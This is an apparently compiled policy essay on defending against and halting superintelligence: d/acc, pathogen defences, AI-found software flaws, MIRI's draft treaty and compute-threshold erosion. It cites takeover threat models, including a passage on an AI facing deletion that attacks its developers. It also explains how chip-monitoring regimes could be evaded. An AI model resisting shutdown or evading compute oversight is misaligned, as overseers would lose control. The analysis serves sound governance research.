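Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather protect potential victims than stop every attacker. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He wants decentralised defences partly because those authorities make mistakes. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

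Buterin applies the idea to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

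This argument requires the second strongest AI to be on the defenders' side and not far behind. Buterin accepts that it can't be far behind, and writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He and Shulman agree that a long lead is powerful, but Shulman sees the safe developer's lead as protection, while Buterin fears that everyone else would have no countermeasures left if the leading AI turned out to be misaligned.

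The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan defend a related position with evidence from older technologies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, over nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nonproliferation, in their view, would delay the spread by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only slightly behind the best ones. For a longer delay, governments would have to license model releases and restrict open models, and perhaps even the movement of researchers.

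Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

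Buterin thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that there may not be enough time. If AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three, the world could not build all these defences first. He would begin with legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, despite his distrust of central control. The cut would slow AI worldwide, though it would apply only to industrial hardware and not to laptops.

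### Defending against an engineered pathogen

An engineered airborne virus is a useful test because both sides of the dispute over Claim A discuss it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI may make the necessary information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. To make these harder to obtain, companies that make custom DNA could screen orders, and suppliers could track dangerous materials. Trusted experts could use AI to try to get past these checks and report the gaps they find. States would probably have to make screening compulsory and get other states to do the same, since an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

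If the attacker succeeded anyway, the defence would depend on reducing the number of people each infected person infects. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut that number by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. The usual estimates are that a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so his claim holds only near the top of his range.

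It also assumes nearly complete coverage. The right-hand column below shows what happens if each measure reaches only 60 per cent of people, assuming people mix at random and the measures work independently.

| Measure | Reduction in spread with full coverage | Reduction with 60 per cent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| Immediate testing and quarantine | 3 times | 1.7 times |
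| Stronger immune defences | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| All three | 18 times | 3.8 times |

A 3.8-fold reduction would stop a virus that spreads like the original strain of Covid, which each infected person passed to about three others, but not one that spreads like measles. An attacker who could design a virus would have reason to choose the more contagious kind.

Households would therefore have to do a lot. Buterin imagines people in 2042 carrying pocket air testers, putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive. In his story, 60 per cent of people do this and the outbreak disappears, but only because most buildings already filter their air. Landlords and employers would have to install those filters years in advance. States would have to monitor wastewater and pay for sequencing that recognises unknown viruses, because ordinary PCR tests find only known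 sequences. Without such sequencing, a virus that spread unnoticed might reach most of the population before anyone looked for it.

Very little of this is invasive in the way the High-tech Panopticon is. The main danger to privacy is that readings from millions of testers could reveal who is ill and where they have been. Buterin would use cryptography to let people pool their readings while minimising the risk of leaks or misuse. The greater political difficulty is getting governments to spend heavily on preparing for an attack that may never come, and getting people to cooperate if it does. Byrnes points out that researchers apparently created a working Covid vaccine in a day, but that failures of coordination and government kept it from helping much. Buterin thinks that compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash that may last for decades.

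Defending against a superintelligence rather than a terrorist would take more than filters. Buterin lists three preconditions: local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He concedes that all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Barten and Martin describe a case in which that deterrent would fail. An AI that expected its developers to delete it would have nothing to lose, so it might attack even with a small chance of success.

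### A first test of a defender's head start

Buterin's precondition about hacking can now be partly tested, because defenders recently had early access to a powerful AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress had become limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them. The total later reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

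Repairs have been much slower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that the project had led to only 217 fixes after seven months (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The gap is very large, though his count may not cover the same flaws as the larger totals, so a ratio of the two would be misleading.

In October, the PHP Foundation announced critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on about 70 per cent of websites. Two defensive teams using AI had found the flaws, and their discovery started a race to patch them before attackers could exploit them. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that the Foundation gave 18 hours' notice of a patch, and details leaked with more than 12 hours to go. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, volunteers did much of the repair work, and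 the first patch did not cover older versions.

Defenders have done better so far than this episode suggests. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google report that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of disclosed flaws, although monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of the year. It concludes that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. But many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. The attackers were also mostly humans with weaker tools, so these results are better evidence of how slowly institutions install protection than of whether a superintelligence could break through it.

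### The facts that would settle the dispute

Much depends on how capable the attacker is. Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from people misusing tools, where defenders can watch an attack, learn from it and recover. In a comment on Barten and Martin's article, the researcher Seth Herd accepts that such defences would work against AGI, but he thinks they would fail against a superintelligence that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. He expects the defences to add months to years of safety. If he is right, Claim A is false for the first dangerous systems and true for later ones.

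People also disagree about whether a single breach would be fatal. Buterin thinks strong defences in some fields can make up for weak ones in others. Barten and Martin also favour several imperfect layers of protection, but note that these fail if winning in one field is enough for a takeover. A city can survive a week without electricity, for example, but secure computers would not make up for a virus that could kill nearly everyone. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

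The lead would also have to last long enough to install the protection. Six months might be enough to repair the most important software, if the people responsible hurried, but not to fit new ventilation in most of the world's buildings. This is a strong argument for starting on defences now, whoever is right about superintelligence. Defenders would also have to stay ahead of each new developer, so their task gets harder every year as the ability to build dangerous AI spreads.

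Someone who expects attackers to stay near human level, and defenders to have years to prepare, can reasonably rely on resilience and ordinary law. But nobody has yet described a lawful defence that would clearly hold against a superintelligence, so these measures are not enough for someone who expects one soon after AGI. In that case, people would be safe only if nobody built a hostile superintelligence, and governments would have to agree to stop anyone from building one before any company had a safe AI to help them.

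## What would a worldwide halt to superintelligence development require?

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed published plan for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. It has fifteen articles in treaty language, with notes explaining the choices. Scher and colleagues released it in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. They describe many of its numbers as best guesses that governments would have to revise.

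The halt would ban the development of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere, and it could last for decades. People could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could still build specialised systems for medical diagnosis or driving, for example. Governments would lift the restrictions only when development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign would be years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

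The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft restricts the steps towards it. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build one.

### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would form an Executive Council and would both have to agree to every decision. The Council could later admit other countries. A technical body under the Council would keep a register of chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

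Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could own large numbers of AI chips and buy more under supervision. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the machines that make them. Members would have to help stop development elsewhere, or at least not obstruct reasonable efforts to do so.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It had a 15-member council that would decide most questions by majority and include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Two members can probably decide faster than fifteen, and no agreement would work without both of the countries that lead in AI. But if there are only two members, either can stop the coalition from acting against it.

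### Limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on how many operations it uses:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first submit their code, their data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
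- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, unless the technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as a medical system.
- For further training of a finished model, known as post-training, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

The lower limit on post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't recall them, but governments can prohibit large improvements to them.

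To see what the limits mean in practice, multiply the number of chips by each chip's operations per second, by the share of its top speed that it reaches in practice (its utilisation), and by the running time in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. In a year, 16 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

At this rate the 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the level that requires permission, six months to reach the post-training limit and five years to reach the limit on new models. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the first and two years for the last, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

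Sixteen H100s is also the most computing power anyone could keep unregistered. Someone with that much could not realistically train a forbidden new model, but under the paper's faster assumptions they could break the post-training limit in about ten weeks with no inspector present. The ban on improving old models would therefore be harder to enforce than the ban on training new ones.

Leading companies train models with far more computing power. Sixteen chips would need about 20 years to match the training of DeepSeek-R1, and at least 50 to match that of GPT-4, which MIRI's *Summary* identifies as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over a thousand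 times the limit. This figure is an extrapolation, but even if it is ten times too high, the limit would stop AI companies from repeating training runs they did years ago. They could still earn money by running their existing models, but not by training better ones.

The authors set the limit slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because they expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect.

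### Finding and watching the chips

A country could evade the limits on training by training in secret, so the draft requires owners to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. This definition is meant to prevent owners from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper.

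The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and when authorities would have to register them.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
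| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Authorities would start with the largest clusters because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Most AI chips are in them, so authorities could register the majority of chips long before the majority of clusters. But the agreement's text allows only 120 days for the whole process, and the smallest clusters would miss that deadline under the paper's own timetable.

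Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and accept monitoring, while a company with a few hundred chips would have to move them to a monitored site and use them over the internet. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and the technical body would certify the destruction of broken ones. MIRI compares the limit of 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academics would be affected too. Sixteen is twice the number that the book describes as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say governments might have to lower the limit to 8.

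These rules would barely affect owners of gaming computers. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so matching 16 H100s would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs. A single PC would need one to three years to reach even the level that requires permission. Authorities would monitor sales of data-centre chips for signs that someone was building a secret cluster, but the draft doesn't require every buyer to register.

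Inspectors in chip factories would track each AI chip from production to installation. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap total production to prevent countries from stockpiling. These inspections are practical because the industry is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them.

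Cloud companies and other data centre operators would face continuous monitoring. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence agencies could get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though other members might consider this unfair.

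Keeping inspectors on site is intrusive, but it makes the draft less dependent on new technology than some other plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey published in April 2026, finds that several international proposals rely on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model. One proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", combines chip registers and compute caps with licences that chips would need to operate. Scher and colleagues think secure remote monitoring might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and governments would need ways to keep them from seeing customers' private data.

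The hardest problem would still be finding secret clusters. Intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips through satellite images, sales records and power consumption, and might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none hides one. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Smugglers have already brought an estimated 100,000 to one million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to exceed the limit on new models in 12 days. This is why the proposal isn't limited to tracking newly made chips, though that would be easier.

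### The ban on research

Even perfect control of chips would not stop algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained at the legal limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and in less than three years, 16 unregistered chips could train such a model in one year. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7 on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop algorithmic research too, although they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

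The draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on training it across many small sites that inspectors might miss. It also restricts work on designing better AI chips and improving how factories make them. Nvidia could replace worn-out chips but might not be allowed to sell a faster generation. Losing those sales would probably cost it more than the inspections would. Officials would decide which restricted research scientists could continue under monitoring and which would be banned entirely.

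This part of the agreement reaches individuals far more than the chip rules do, because it applies to people because of what they know, regardless of where they work or what equipment they own. Governments would have to stop them from publishing or funding banned work, helping a foreign colleague with it, or teaching it, even with only a whiteboard.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, perhaps with someone from the interviewee's own government present. Officials could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter violations, and the authors think these may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could consider extending the definition of crimes against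 humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence.

How many people this would affect depends on where governments draw the line. One paper estimates that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI and that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The staff estimate is based on a count of 2,708 contributors to six well-known models, with an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people is possible, but monitoring tens of millions would be mass surveillance. For hardware, the paper suggests watching companies instead of individual engineers.

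The draft's general categories don't settle which research should be banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check compliance with such a ban but deliberately leaves open which research it should cover. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. For instance, a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a general one.

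Enforcement would be easier because few people can advance the most capable AI, and they need compute to test their ideas. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, and monitoring researchers' careers or offering asylum to whistleblowers only works on humans. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people exploring a completely different approach to AI on ordinary computers would also be difficult to find.

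### Catching violators and stopping them

The coalition would rely heavily on spying. Members would use satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence to look for secret projects, and would promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring. The United States and China would each run an independent investigation and have access to everything the technical body learned.

Insiders would be another source of information. The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, from chip suppliers to public officials, and it protects their families too. It cancels any contract that would keep these whistleblowers silent and offers them asylum abroad. Governments could also pay them, but the authors warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

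If members suspected a particular site, they could request a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Council must approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of the 15 members. A veto would look suspicious and might lead the other side to retaliate, but it would still prevent inspectors from finding out what was inside the building.

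A country facing an accusation would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. This is fast for diplomacy, but a cluster of 10,000 chips can pass the limit on new models in 28 hours, less time than the country has to acknowledge the accusation. Passing the limit would not by itself create a superintelligence, but inspectors would need to catch a violation while it was happening.

The Council could respond by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and by calling for sanctions. If these failed, the draft would let members sabotage a project through hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat such action as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review it afterwards.

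These measures could be used against countries that had never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. It would still face force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### The authors' verdict

In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still judge the agreement technically sufficient if governments implement it now, and still warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will is missing. Their claim that it is sufficient is more convincing for training than for research. Inspectors can look for the chips, electricity and staff that a large training run needs, but developing a new idea may take only a few people and an ordinary computer. Methods may also be improving much faster than threefold a year. In its own December 2025 analysis, MIRI suggested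 that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold each year. The ban is supposed to interrupt this trend, but if it only slowed the trend, officials would have to keep lowering the limits.

The verdict also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, the authors thought these models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research. Once a finished model can do that, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors also have to watch what people use the model for. The authors say this would be more invasive, and they aren't sure it would work.

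Scher and colleagues think leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. Their draft would require a lot from those leaders, however, including that the United States give up its lead in AI. A harsher agreement would have governments destroy existing AI chips and dismantle the factories that make them, so a country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using safe AI, and accepted that a violator could then move much faster.

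### What weaker plans would leave uncovered

A cap on training compute without a ban on research would spare individuals most of the burden. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a cap would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. It might delay superintelligence, but the length of the delay would depend on what researchers discovered, which no government controls.

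Other plans would let development continue and stop it later. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan is for the United States and China to agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips, developers would train models only in audited data centres, and researchers would work openly.

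This would keep the benefits of six more years of progress and give governments time to prepare, but it would not protect anyone from an accident or misuse before 2035. MIRI's halt is meant to begin before AI can automate AI research, whereas an AI at the level of top experts could presumably do that research already. Someone would then have to verify that no country was secretly using its existing models to develop better ones.

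Compute would also keep growing during the pause, so a secret project that started behind could reach the frozen frontier sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that joint progress on safety would make cheating less attractive, and that this could determine whether a five-year pause holds. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that anyone can count on solving alignment in that time.

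Any plan that waits for a capability threshold also needs a way to recognise it before a model crosses it. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful models, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can measure this during training, but a better score doesn't show which new abilities a model has gained. Limits that companies set for themselves also wouldn't bind a company or government that declined to take part.

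National laws have a similar gap. An American bill would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but one country's ban leaves developers elsewhere free to continue.

Preparing for a halt without starting one would require the least of governments at first. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then using it for a coordinated halt at some point. Governments could begin by tracking chips and testing inspection methods while companies continued to train new models. The earlier treaty draft advises against keeping a halt merely as an option, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. A switch would protect people only if governments used it before anyone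 trained a dangerous model, probably without proof that the next model would be dangerous.

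## Would the controls have to become more intrusive over time?

Training methods improve every year, so the best model that anyone can train within a fixed compute limit keeps getting more capable. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller computers under inspection. Controls that began with a few large data centres could spread to universities, small firms and eventually private homes.

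*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule. Officials regulate whoever exceeds a set number on one measure, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, more strictly. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A limit in dollars weakens even faster than one in FLOP, because a dollar buys more computing every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

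Experts don't agree on the starting point either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a compute threshold, and those thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a new model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. That would keep the threshold up to date, but inspectors would have more sites to cover after each change. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start.

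### Claim B

Byrnes's Claim A is that even a safe AGI couldn't protect people by acceptable means. His Claim B is that within years, not decades, of the first dangerous AGI, a great many actors will have enough compute to build another. The two claims reinforce each other, because the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to refuse a safe design.

Byrnes guesses that a single GPU already performs enough operations per second to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and that only the right learning algorithm is missing. He bases Claim B on this guess rather than on current trends. Shulman replied that Nvidia's A100 chip may match a brain in operations but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, probably orders of magnitude less per operation than a brain has. Byrnes accepts that most alignment researchers expect the first AGIs to need enormous amounts of compute, and expect that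 requirement to then fall very gradually over a long period. If they are right, governments could keep inspecting large sites for many years.

Claim B is about how much compute a dangerous system needs, so it can hold even if the best systems always need the largest sites, as people sometimes argue in defence of this second view. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead. Both effects can continue indefinitely, with models still improving in the largest data centres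 while the last decade's best models become feasible on ordinary computers.

### Why the estimates differ

How soon ordinary progress could make Claim B true depends on how quickly the compute requirement falls. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year, partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training, so it leaves out improvements from later stages, such as teaching models to reason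 step by step.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured broader abilities. They combined 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models, and assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But they could estimate k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Two of these give rates of 4 and 5, and the third gives 20. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

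In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI examined how quickly other developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. For successive levels on an index of AI capability, he measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57, which he rounds to 60. Neither figure is very reliable, because the rate was as low as 2 for some levels and 30,000 for one. He expects a rate of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

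One commenter objected that unusually wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one of the Llama models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, but forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall on the same measure over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these studies, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

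Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher deliberately included them. Including them is right for governing AI if a dangerous model already exists, because evaders would copy whatever they could. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation lets developers match known capabilities with less compute, not surpass them with the same compute. Someone building the first dangerous model would have no such model to copy, so one of the slower rates would apply. This is another reason to act before anyone trains one.

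### From 10,000 chips to one

If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of R is

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. The table shows how many years it would be until fewer chips could train it in the same time.

| Annual fall in required compute | Until 100 chips are enough | Until 10 chips are enough | Until 1 chip is enough |
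|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

A site with 100 chips would already be hard for intelligence services to find. A site with ten, a thousandfold reduction from 10,000, would be too small to require registration under MIRI's draft agreement. If the dangerous model took 100,000 chips instead, the number needed would fall to each of these levels about two years later at the slowest rate and seven months later at the fastest.

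Controls would have to tighten as training dangerous AI came to require fewer chips. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, or limit their memory. If developers learned to spread training across many small sites, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled adversary might disguise them. That would extend monitoring from chip owners to the traffic of internet customers in general. Once a single consumer computer was enough, even supporters of a halt would be reluctant to extend the controls to it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would not be morally desirable in any case.

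Developers can also get more capability without a larger training run, by adapting an existing model or letting a finished one run longer on each task. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit on adaptation. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes impose no duties for running a model, however long it runs. Barnett points out that if dangerous results took a lot of running time, only large sites could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those sites.

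### Would a halt slow the erosion?

The table assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, but a halt would probably slow it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared older and newer designs at several scales. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older kind of network it replaced in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two changes, the move to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, account for most of the gains they estimate. Much of the measured progress therefore came from larger training runs, which increased the benefit of the same two ideas. If training runs stopped growing, those gains would stop. People with few chips would also benefit less from such ideas than the leading companies do.

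This is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but the experiments were small. None used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in a recent year when training compute grew little. It thinks the likelier explanation is better data, which a cap on compute doesn't restrict.

Byrnes argues for a much lower rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the same two changes, improvements to the core learning method have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in the compute requirement would take 26 years. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000.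 Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years for better methods and data. This means the compute requirement fell by slightly less than half each year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take about ten and a half years. He wrote the analysis quickly and says he is not an expert on the subject.

He is no less worried about Claim B despite his low estimate, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace today's language models and to need very little compute. Scher and colleagues also think other approaches would probably use far less compute. If they are right, the trend could look reassuring until shortly before the controls failed. Little evidence supports this prediction so far, but measurements of language models can't refute it.

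The erosion could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic research is largely intellectual work, which AI systems might automate early. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware improvements double the computing power a dollar buys about every two years. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress each year, that would cut the cost of training a given model a thousandfold in 4.8 years, instead of 6.3 with algorithmic progress alone. MIRI's draft would restrict both algorithmic and hardware research, so erosion should be slower under it than under a cap on compute alone.

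### What the leaders' advantage is worth

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest developers, which would give society some time to prepare. They suggest using that time to find out what the models can do and to build defences. By the time a small group could train a given dangerous model, the largest developers might have a much stronger one to defend against it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

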